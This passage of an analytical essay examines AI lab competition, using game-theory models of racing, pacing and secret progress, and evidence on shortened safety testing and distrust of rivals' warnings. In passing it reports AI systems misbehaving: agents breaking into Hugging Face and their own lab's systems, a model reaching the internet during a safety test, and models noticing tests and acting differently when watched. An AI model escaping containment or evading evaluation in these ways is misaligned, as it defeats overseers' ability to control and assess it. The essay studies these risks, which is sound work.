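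But labs can't bluff for as long as Khrushchev did about his missiles, because customers and outside testers soon try whatever they release. A rival's pause is harder for labs to check than missile numbers were, because satellite photos can't show what a data centre's chips are working on.

Both stories are famous partly because the feared rival turned out to be behind, so they are weak evidence that rivals are usually slower than they seem. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years before the date the CIA had considered most likely.

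### Does competition shorten safety testing?

The best-known evidence about a real lab is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report on OpenAI. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. The word "reckless" came from someone testing OpenAI's models at the time.

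A summary on Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter and that the tests had become less thorough as well as shorter. All three outlets were repeating the same report, so they don't corroborate one another, but a report based on eight people is harder to dismiss than one based on a single disgruntled employee.

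OpenAI did not give a competing figure when Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, asked about the story the following week. A spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous models, which covers which risks to test for but doesn't show how long the testers actually had. Obsolete also quotes a former employee who said that information about safety procedures was so divided up inside OpenAI that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. That is a serious criticism, but it also limits what the newspaper's sources could have known. A tester who had a week might not have seen other teams' earlier work.

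The evidence that some testers had less time is therefore fairly good, but it is much less clear that competition was the reason. City AM plausibly links the change to OpenAI's race against Google, Meta and xAI. However, OpenAI was also releasing models more often by 2025, and an update to a familiar model may need less testing than GPT-4 did. Automated tests can also save time without lowering the standard. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need testing times for many comparable models and the release dates of rivals' models.

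No lab appears to publish such a series, and the dates available from later cases are only rough substitutes. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for 42 days before the company announced it, and OpenAI took an extra 25 days over its open-weight model. Neither figure fits the claim that labs now generally test for only a few days. But both developers chose to hold these models back and talk about it, so the figures probably overstate the time an ordinary release gets. Staff can also use a model for weeks while safety testers have it for only a few days.

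Testers may also need more time than they used to. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) explains that when a model recognises that someone is testing it, evaluators have to work out how it would behave when it thinks nobody is watching. Two weeks of testing in 2026 could therefore provide less assurance than two weeks did in 2023. Axios also notes that outside testing depends on companies agreeing to it, so a lab in a hurry can limit the evaluators' time without breaking any rule.

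If competition shortens testing, a rival's delay should ease some of the pressure and let other labs test for longer. Release dates alone can't show whether this happens, because a lab could add a week of tests without anyone outside noticing.

### Which evidence is most useful?

Dated records of what labs did are the most useful evidence about how labs behave, especially legal filings and incident reports that a company would be punished or embarrassed for getting wrong. These records are about the labs themselves, though there are few of them and they usually don't show why a lab made each decision.

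Insiders' accounts of testing cover conduct that no public record shows, but the sources are often anonymous, may have grievances and see only part of the company. If several insiders independently gave the same dates, their accounts would be stronger evidence than an executive's general assurance.

Historical cases rank third as evidence. The governments involved faced real secrecy and very high stakes, so the cases show how a capable organisation can misread a quiet rival. But we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because writers choose the most memorable examples.

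The experiment with people is more systematic than the historical cases, but it removes the uncertainty that makes a delay hard to interpret. It should rank fourth for this subject, or higher if someone repeated it with a registered test of the imitation effect and let players conceal or misreport their choices.

Formal models rank below it because their results depend on the modellers' assumptions. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one such model, and another comes from the research institute RAND. In both, competitors have incentives to hurry. This shows that the worry is coherent, but not how strong those incentives are at any particular lab. Simulations with language models rank last because their results can depend more on the wording of the instructions than on the competition.

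## How does hidden progress inside a lab change the inference?

A lab can stop releasing models without slowing development. It may keep training and using better systems that nobody outside has seen, so a rival that releases nothing may be cautious, stuck or far ahead. Each possibility calls for a different response, but they can look the same from outside for months.

Hidden progress leaves few records, so most of the careful work on this problem uses mathematical models. These models are useful for finding out which assumptions make secrecy dangerous, although their results differ on this. They can't predict what a particular lab will do.

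### Knowing a rival's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

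If the winning team avoids disaster, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model covers three cases. In the first, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. Today's labs are probably somewhere between the second and third cases, because they learn something about one another from public releases.

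Suppose there are two labs, with µ at 2 and *e* at 1. Lab A has a capability of 1.5 and Lab B has 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.65, so A wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

Now suppose both labs can see both capabilities. B is only 0.2 behind, so it can win by setting its safety level slightly more than 0.2 below A's. Losing is worth nothing to B, so it will do this as long as it can keep some safety. A can stop it only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, because B would then have to give up all precautions just to draw level. A still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen to 80%.

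If B's capability were 0.3, the gap would be 1.2. A could then choose complete safety and still win, and knowing this would cut the risk from 25% to zero. In this model, such knowledge lowers the risk when the labs' capabilities are far apart but raises it when they are close. The table shows the chance of disaster for two labs, averaged over all possible capabilities using the paper's formulas.

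| Setting | Labs know nobody's capability | Labs know only their own | Labs know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The zeros come from the odd assumption that a lab has no idea of its own strength. Real labs have some idea. A lab with none expects to win half the time, so by cutting safety it endangers a prize it may well win anyway.

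The second row qualifies the paper's main claim that more information makes the race more dangerous. A lab that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, regardless of its rival's capability, and when µ is 1 every lab is fairly weak. In that case, letting the labs see each other's capabilities makes the race safer on average.

A safety delay can reveal this kind of information. When OpenAI held back Astra because of its hacking skills, competitors learned roughly how far OpenAI had got. Under this theoretical model, that would give a lab just behind reason to cut its precautions and a lab far behind reason to stop trying to win.

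### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up but apply it to two states building a dangerous military technology. In their model, luck also affects who wins, and a number they call decisiveness determines how much. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 88% of the time when it is 10, and almost always when it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite, so the higher score always wins.

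When luck also affects who wins, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. States that learn they are close still cut safety. But when decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting safety to get a small lead, and the calming effect of public knowledge on states that are far apart matters more.

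The two papers agree that enmity makes competitors less careful and that openness can make races worse when they are close. They disagree about how often openness does more harm than good. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser can also cause a disaster, and the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. This fits AI better than a model in which only the winner can do damage, since a lab in second place can have an accident too.

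Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when developers must search widely for an idea that works. New frontier models are mostly larger or better-trained versions of old ones, which suggests that the AI race is highly decisive. But the labs keep overtaking one another, and none has yet won a final victory by being first. This evidence seems stronger for now, so knowledge of rivals should usually lower the danger. That would change if a lead of a few months allowed a lab to automate its research and pull permanently ahead.

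### What a long silence means

In both of those models, each side chooses only once, but a rival watching a delay has to keep revising its view as the weeks pass.

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a patent race between two firms. Each firm improves its invention in random steps that the other can't see, and pays to stay in the race. Either can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, and the first to patent has the advantage. A firm knows nothing about its rival's progress except that the rival hasn't patented yet. For AI labs, releasing a model corresponds to patenting.

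In equilibrium, each firm patents once its invention is good enough. As time passes without a patent from its rival, a firm can infer that the rival has probably made more progress, but also that the rival's invention is not yet good enough to patent.

In a simplified example, a lab releases a model after three breakthroughs, which arrive at random about once a month. After one month without a release, there is a 20% chance that the lab has made two of them and needs only one more. After four months, the chance is 62%. A competitor should therefore worry more that a release is close the longer the lab goes without one.

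In Hopenhayn and Squintani's full model, this fear makes both firms willing to patent less valuable inventions as time passes. A lab's equivalent would be releasing a less finished model, perhaps with less testing. A believable announcement of a training pause could interrupt this decline in standards, because it would give competitors an explanation for the lab's silence other than steady hidden progress.

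In this model, a long silence is a sign that the rival is about to move, but also that it is not far ahead, because a firm that was far ahead would already have patented. The inference that a silent rival is not far ahead is much weaker for AI labs. A lab can use an unreleased AI model to build the next one, so it has less need to release, and its competitors can no longer put an upper limit on its progress. METR's autumn review of Anthropic suggests that the benefit of using unreleased models this way is already large.

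Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, suppose that a firm doesn't know whether it has a competitor until the competitor moves. Competitive pressure then doesn't simply build over time, presumably because a firm that sees no rival move for long enough begins to doubt that it has one. Frontier labs know who their competitors are, but they may not know whether any of them is pursuing a particular method.

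A rival may also be silent because it has privately learned something discouraging about a project both firms are pursuing, as Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021) point out in *Negative results in science*. Research they cite on drug companies provides some evidence that firms reason this way. The companies were more likely to abandon a project after a competitor using similar technology dropped out, even though they then had less reason to fear being beaten.

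### When two labs can hold back together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, appeared in September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing. It models two firms that can respond to each other's actions. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps the capability it has built.

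A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm at full speed outpaces the threshold, and a firm at speed *g* keeps pace with it. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove the hazard at once, because a model already above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

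A firm's profit is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms care only about profit and ignore any harm to the public.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the paper's term for the constant hazard that would give endless racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the real hazard, which may rise. The example in the table sets α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5.

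| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, both are better off racing, and better information about each other won't slow them down. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival's path stays the same. If the hazard is larger than that, racing forever can't be an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

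Between the cutoffs, the firms have an assurance game. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3. Pacing together is then worth 0.400 to each firm per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.345 for racing together. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and gets 0.340.

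In this model, firms can pace without slowing at the same time. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides when to wait for it. Under this model, a trailing lab that keeps releasing models during the leader's pause isn't breaking any understanding. Meta's releases in October 2026 could be an attempt to exploit OpenAI's troubles, but they would also be consistent with pacing by the leading labs.

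Even firms that follow the pacing strategy may race if they are too far above the safety threshold, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, two tied firms would pause only if safety would catch up within about 0.12 units of time. A lab that hopes others will join its pause therefore has a reason to start it early.

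### Why a longer deployment lag makes restraint harder

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. The paper then adds a deployment lag, *L*, between when a firm develops a new capability and when it deploys it. Its rival can't see the capability until then.

Suppose Labs A and B have both been pacing, and A secretly goes to full speed. For a time *L*, B sees only models that A developed before it sped up, so B keeps pacing. A gains ground at a rate of 1 − *g*, so it is ahead by *L* × (1 − *g*) when the evidence reaches B. B then starts racing too, but neither lab can go faster than full speed, so B never closes the gap and A earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. B's threat to race is meant to deter A, but B can carry it out only after A has secured its lead.

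With a lag of 1, A's permanent lead is 0.5, which makes its profits about 65% higher than if B had drawn level. The next table uses the same numbers as before, with a constant hazard of 0.9.

| Lag | A's permanent lead | Value to A of racing in secret | Value to A of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Racing in secret becomes the better choice once the lag passes about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, so this figure can't be converted into months. The break-even lag also depends heavily on the hazard. If the hazard were 0.6, the break-even lag would fall to about 0.09, so labs would keep pacing only if each could see the other's progress almost immediately. Labs can't sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and they can sustain it at any lag if the hazard is 1 or more.

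A lab that pauses training slows its hidden progress. But if it finishes a model and withholds it while its staff keep using it, it lengthens the lag before competitors can see its progress. A competitor then has to wait longer to find out whether the lab is racing, and might start racing itself as a precaution. Withholding the model may still be right, because it protects the public, but it does little to reassure competitors unless the lab also gives them some way to follow its internal progress.

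Secrecy can hide restraint as well as progress. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop developing for good but whose rivals learn of the stop only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger keeps growing because its rival is still developing. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even where no such equilibrium exists when firms see each other stop immediately. Anthropic's summer pause shows how such a delay can arise in practice, since no competitor could respond to the pause until the company disclosed it.

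### Does openness help or harm?

The models conflict mainly because they allow firms to do different things with what they learn. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns its rival's capability can use the knowledge only to decide how hard to compete. The same is largely true in the patent race. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that secrecy prolongs the race, because firms that can see each other's progress each try to move first and expect the other to do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a firm can reward restraint by continuing to pace, and punish cheating by racing.

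Openness should therefore help where labs would return one another's restraint, and may do harm where they only want to win a close race. It might also make agreements easier to reach. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having every firm promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which leaves less to compete for. If the firms pledge two-thirds of the prize, and consider its going to those causes half as bad as a disaster, the pledge halves their effective enmity. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%.

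When firms know one another's capabilities, an unregulated race becomes more dangerous, but Bova and colleagues find that firms also often have more reason to join such an agreement.

A moderate improvement in transparency could still backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that aren't sure whether their rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm now loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first. The equilibrium returns only when detection becomes even faster.

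A lab could announce that it has postponed a training run without revealing how good its best model is. Competitors could then respond to that restraint while learning less about whether they were close enough to win by cutting corners. The case for disclosing a lab's conduct is therefore stronger than the case for disclosing its exact rank. But conduct and rank are hard to separate when a lab delays because a model has become dangerously capable, as happened with Astra.

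### How well do the assumptions fit today's labs?

Several labs are competing at or near the frontier, so the assumption of only two firms fits badly. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas allow for more teams. With five labs, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 60% when no lab has any information and about 67% in each of the other two conditions. In this case, the number of competitors matters far more than what they know about one another.

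Additional labs also make pacing harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on the most capable firm, so two labs that hold back gain little safety if a third passes them. *Racing to Ruin* finds that competition can't push the technology past a certain limit, and extends this result to more than two firms if every firm sees immediately when another stops.

In practice, the lag before competitors see a lab's progress isn't fixed, because labs choose when to release their models, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. Competitors may learn of hidden progress sooner through leaks or departing staff, or later if the lab decides to keep a model for its own use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a METR report for the gap between internal and public capabilities but doesn't estimate how long that gap is.

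The lag model also assumes that hidden capability brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. Both assumptions are wrong for today's labs. Internal models speed up research, so a lab that raced in secret could gain more from cheating than the lag model implies. But internal models can also do harm before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The lab would therefore face some of the risk earlier, which makes cheating less attractive.

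In the pacing model, safety advances at a rate the firms can't change. In reality, labs do much of the safety research themselves and can move staff to it, as Anthropic did in November. If such efforts raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. A hazard of 0.9 would then be high enough to rule out endless racing. This strengthens the case for delays that labs really spend on safety. Competitors might still prefer to let someone else do the research and use the results.

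The firms also know how slowing down will affect their own future, and the conclusions are sensitive to this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker result than *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In Tan's model, a disaster hurts a firm equally whether that firm or its rival deploys first, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision about when to deploy. Coming second is also worth almost nothing, so firms race however terrible the disaster would be.

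Tan's assumption is reasonable for a lab in third place, whose delay wouldn't stop the leaders from deploying a dangerous model, but less so for the leader, whose delay can postpone the danger. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't deter developers from racing. The training pauses of summer 2026 are modest evidence against that prediction, although they lasted only weeks.

The least realistic assumption may be that everyone agrees on the hazard. In the numerical example, a lab that estimated the hazard at 0.4 would expect to do better by racing, while one that estimated it at 0.9 would prefer to pace if its rival did too. The first lab would keep racing even if it could see everything the second was doing, unless the second convinced it that the hazard was greater.

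## Why do labs distrust a rival's warning of danger?

A lab that thinks the danger is small has no reason to slow down unless someone changes its mind. The people with the most alarming evidence often work for its competitors, who would gain ground if it slowed down. The lab therefore has to judge whether a warning is honest or a tactic, usually without seeing the tests behind it.

### Two labs with private alarms

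*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, formally models this suspicion. Only the abstract appears to be public, so outsiders can't yet check the equations or how much the results depend on particular assumptions.

The model has two competing labs. Each has an early warning system that gives it private evidence of a coming danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that announces a safety delay and gives its reasons does both.

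The first result is what the abstract calls a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state even after conditions have changed. Here, labs fear losing their position in the race, so they demand too much evidence before they act, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about coordinated safety work. Suppose each lab would start this work at a 20% chance of disaster if it had no competitor, but waits for 50% because it has one. If both labs' tests indicate a 35% chance, neither lab starts.

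The same fear can affect the lab that gives the warning. It may believe its own warning and still keep training, which will look like proof that the warning is insincere.

The second result is that selective disclosure, which means showing a rival only some of the evidence, can undermine trust in shared evidence if a lab uses it to make a danger look more severe.

A calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why. Suppose a lab runs 20 independent tests on a model. Each test has a 50% chance of giving an alarming result if the model is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe. The lab publishes a single alarming result. A rival that initially thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous, and believes this was the only test, should raise its estimate to 91%. But a safe model would produce at least one alarming result in 20 tests about 64% of the time. If the rival suspects the lab of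 publishing only its worst result, it should therefore raise its estimate to no more than 61%.

If a lab published all 20 of its results, ten alarming ones would leave almost no doubt that the model was dangerous, and only one would leave almost no doubt that it was safe. But the lab could publish a single alarming result in either case. Once rivals expect labs to pick their worst results, they also doubt an honest lab that publishes only a sample.

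A lab can have innocent reasons for leaving details out of a warning. An article in War on the Rocks draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. States need to see enough to judge what an adversary is doing, but the same access can expose secrets. A full account of how a lab found a dangerous skill could likewise show a competitor how to build it.

Even with complete disclosure, labs may disagree if they interpret the evidence differently. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, with the disputed attempts to teach language to apes. It rejects the argument that scheming would be so catastrophic that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of it. It also warns that work that isn't credible damages the whole field. A model's written reasoning may look like a plan to deceive,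 but that text only partly reflects how the model reached its answer. The early-warning paper bases its proposed procedure for scoring warnings on a published safety case about scheming, so it has to deal with this kind of disputed evidence.

### Why it helps if the rival can almost check

According to the early-warning paper, a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it will soon be able to check the evidence itself. A lab has little to gain from exaggerating if its competitor will run the same test next month, find nothing and discount the next warning. A competitor that can almost run the test may also have seen early signs of the problem in its own models.

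When Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos was dangerously good at hacking, most competitors had no comparable model and had to rely on Anthropic's word or on partners' reports. By the time OpenAI gave a similar warning about GPT-6 Astra in August, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for more than five months. They couldn't test Astra, but they knew that a model could have such skills.

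The condition is hardest to meet when a lab is far ahead. The leader may then find a danger that competitors could not reproduce for months, and it would clearly benefit from delaying them. As the lead shrinks, competitors can check its warnings more easily. But in the race models described earlier, a trailing lab is also more tempted to cut its precautions when the gap is small.

A public forecasting model could reduce dependence on any one lab's word. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has published a model of whether oversight can keep up with AI, and invited safety experts to criticise it. The group hopes an early warning system would let many organisations respond to risks on their own, but it doesn't claim to have built one. Anyone can examine a published model's assumptions, though its forecasts would still depend partly on data only the labs have. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*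 (2026) proposes an independent group that would receive labs' early reports of misaligned models.

### Sacks against Amodei

The best-known accusation that safety warnings serve the labs that issue them comes from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he accused Anthropic of exaggerating real risks, saying it had a habit of presenting "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic profile from Freedom Bunker, also quotes him as saying that loss of control and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm.

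In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a company bends regulation to its advantage, usually against smaller competitors. Clark called the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

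The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei predict that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Outsiders can't tell whether Amodei made the prediction, because the story is hearsay and the denial comes from an interested party.

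Sacks also repeated his argument that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture by using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet. He said a new regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers wait to renew their licences. In his view, American labs would have to wait for their models to be tested and approved while Chinese labs carried on.

Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. He denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main reason the public dislikes AI. He called the dislike "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism was that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered the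 benefits they promised.

Sacks has interests of his own. Gizmodo noted that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, which new rules might burden. Anyone who rejects Anthropic's warnings because the company has a motive should reject his dismissal of them for the same reason.

### What rival executives have said

Two heads of competing labs have made similar accusations. Elon Musk echoed Sacks in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Rebuts Sacks as White House Approves Claude for Government Use*. In April 2026, Altman compared Anthropic's warnings about Mythos to selling bomb shelters. But Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by mid-September both men had responded favourably to Amodei's call for pacing.

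The obvious explanation for Altman's change is that he had come to see the danger differently. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and he had admitted that the company's unreleased models were misaligned to various degrees. No known event similarly explains Musk's change. Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and a trailing lab has good reason to applaud when the leader proposes that everyone slow down. A rival's praise is therefore no more reliable as evidence than its accusations.

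Clark's reaction to the Hugging Face attack is a rarer case, because a senior figure at one lab commented in detail on another lab's evidence. In *Import AI 468*, his newsletter of 10 August, Clark (2026) treated the danger as real and wrote that the world was not prepared for such incidents. He didn't accuse OpenAI of hype, but he worried that it hadn't said whether it kept training the same model after the model's agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems. Mowshowitz had concluded that OpenAI did keep training it. Clark stressed that he had no inside information and urged OpenAI to disclose what it had done.

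Clark's complaint is also about selective disclosure, but in the opposite direction from the case in the early-warning paper. A lab can make a danger look worse by publishing its most alarming result, or make its own response look better by omitting what it did next. Clark also had an interest, since Anthropic benefits if OpenAI looks careless.

### The charge without a lie

The most serious version of the charge allows that the person giving the warning is sincere. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. As evidence, he says Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The share sale went ahead in November and raised $81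 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News.

On this view, even a sincere lab will pay most attention to the dangers that suit its interests. It will most easily publish results that also advertise its power, and it will favour rules it can tolerate. Exemptions for small companies don't fully answer this concern, because a company big enough to challenge Anthropic would be too big to qualify. A queue for testing could also keep the labs in roughly their current order, which would benefit the leader most.

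Self-interest can also lead a lab to understate the danger. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify building frontier models itself. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has a reason to describe the dangers as serious enough to need regulation, but not so serious that the company should close. A competitor that corrects only for exaggeration could then underestimate the danger.

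The best answer to the charge of regulatory capture is that the proposed rules would probably bind the leading lab first. In November Amodei called for a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds, which the leading lab would normally reach first, unless safety and security had improved to match. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that, under his proposals, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would take a considerable risk by giving officials that power over its best product, unless it was confident of passing the tests.

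Kahn's more general reply is that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they face food-safety, labour and liability rules that chains probably find easier to meet. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about an industry in which only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model.

Anthropic's warnings have also brought it trouble. Lee argues that the company's stance on AI safety made it a target for the White House. Kahn reports that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, soon after Anthropic released it. Kahn doesn't attribute the restriction to the company's warnings, but such an order is easier to justify when the developer itself describes this class of model as dangerous. Anthropic also gave up months of sales by acting on its warning about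 Mythos.

These losses are limited evidence against the idea that warnings are simply good business. The administration had approved Claude for government use while Sacks was attacking Anthropic, as Particle.news noted, and the share sale suggests that investors were not put off. A warning made for business reasons can also backfire, so the backlash would be better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic had expected it and spoken anyway.

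Warnings from employees are harder to explain as corporate strategy. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao feared that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both asked for a slowdown that would include their own employer.

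### When two labs find the same danger

A lab that finds a hazard in its own records no longer has to trust the competitor that reported it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported incidents of their own, which made it hard for any of them to dismiss the danger as OpenAI's invention.

The labs still disagreed about what to do. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* reports that Meta was investigating how one of its models had reached the internet during a safety test and accessed another organisation's systems. The incident may have convinced Zuckerberg that the hazard was real, but he still argued that any policy that slowed American releases, even by a month, could erode the country's lead. He wanted the government to see new capabilities early so that it could protect critical systems.

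Critics outside the labs may not count a second warning as independent. Sacks complained in August that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was behind the same plan for a regulator as Amodei. Their agreement fits Sacks's view that two large companies would both benefit from the rules, but it also fits the view that two competitors had separately become alarmed. Matching test results would be better evidence, especially from a lab that had been reluctant to publish them, because a shared interest in regulation doesn't enable two companies to produce the same fault in their models.

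Each lab has an incentive to go too fast even when all of them agree completely about a hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that each count only their own share of a danger that threatens all of them. With four labs, each counts a quarter of the danger, which affects its choice in the same way as counting all of it and quadrupling every private gain from speed. In that model, labs that fully believe one another's warnings still develop faster than they would under a common rule.

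Tan's model predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot," wouldn't deter developers from racing. Tan adds that such a disaster would even speed up a lab that rated its own chances above its rival's. It would slow the race only if it led to outside penalties or an agreement to share the winnings.

Competitors find it easier to issue a warning together when the remedy doesn't slow any of them down. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Mowshowitz reported the statement in *AI #197* but was still waiting for the facts behind it to become clearer.

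A claim to have broken encryption is also unusually easy to check. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A sceptical competitor could choose such a number, ask for its factors and confirm the answer with one multiplication, without learning how the other lab had found them. There is no equally quick test for whether a model is scheming. The joint statement also asked organisations to replace their encryption, which the three labs could support without giving one another a competitive advantage.

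## What does distrust do to joint safety commitments?

Competing labs find it harder to promise a joint slowdown than to issue a joint statement on encryption. A lab that keeps its promise to slow down falls behind if the others break theirs, so its willingness to sign depends on whether it expects them to keep theirs.

### How much trust does restraint need?

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one lab, and the other's are the same.

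| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

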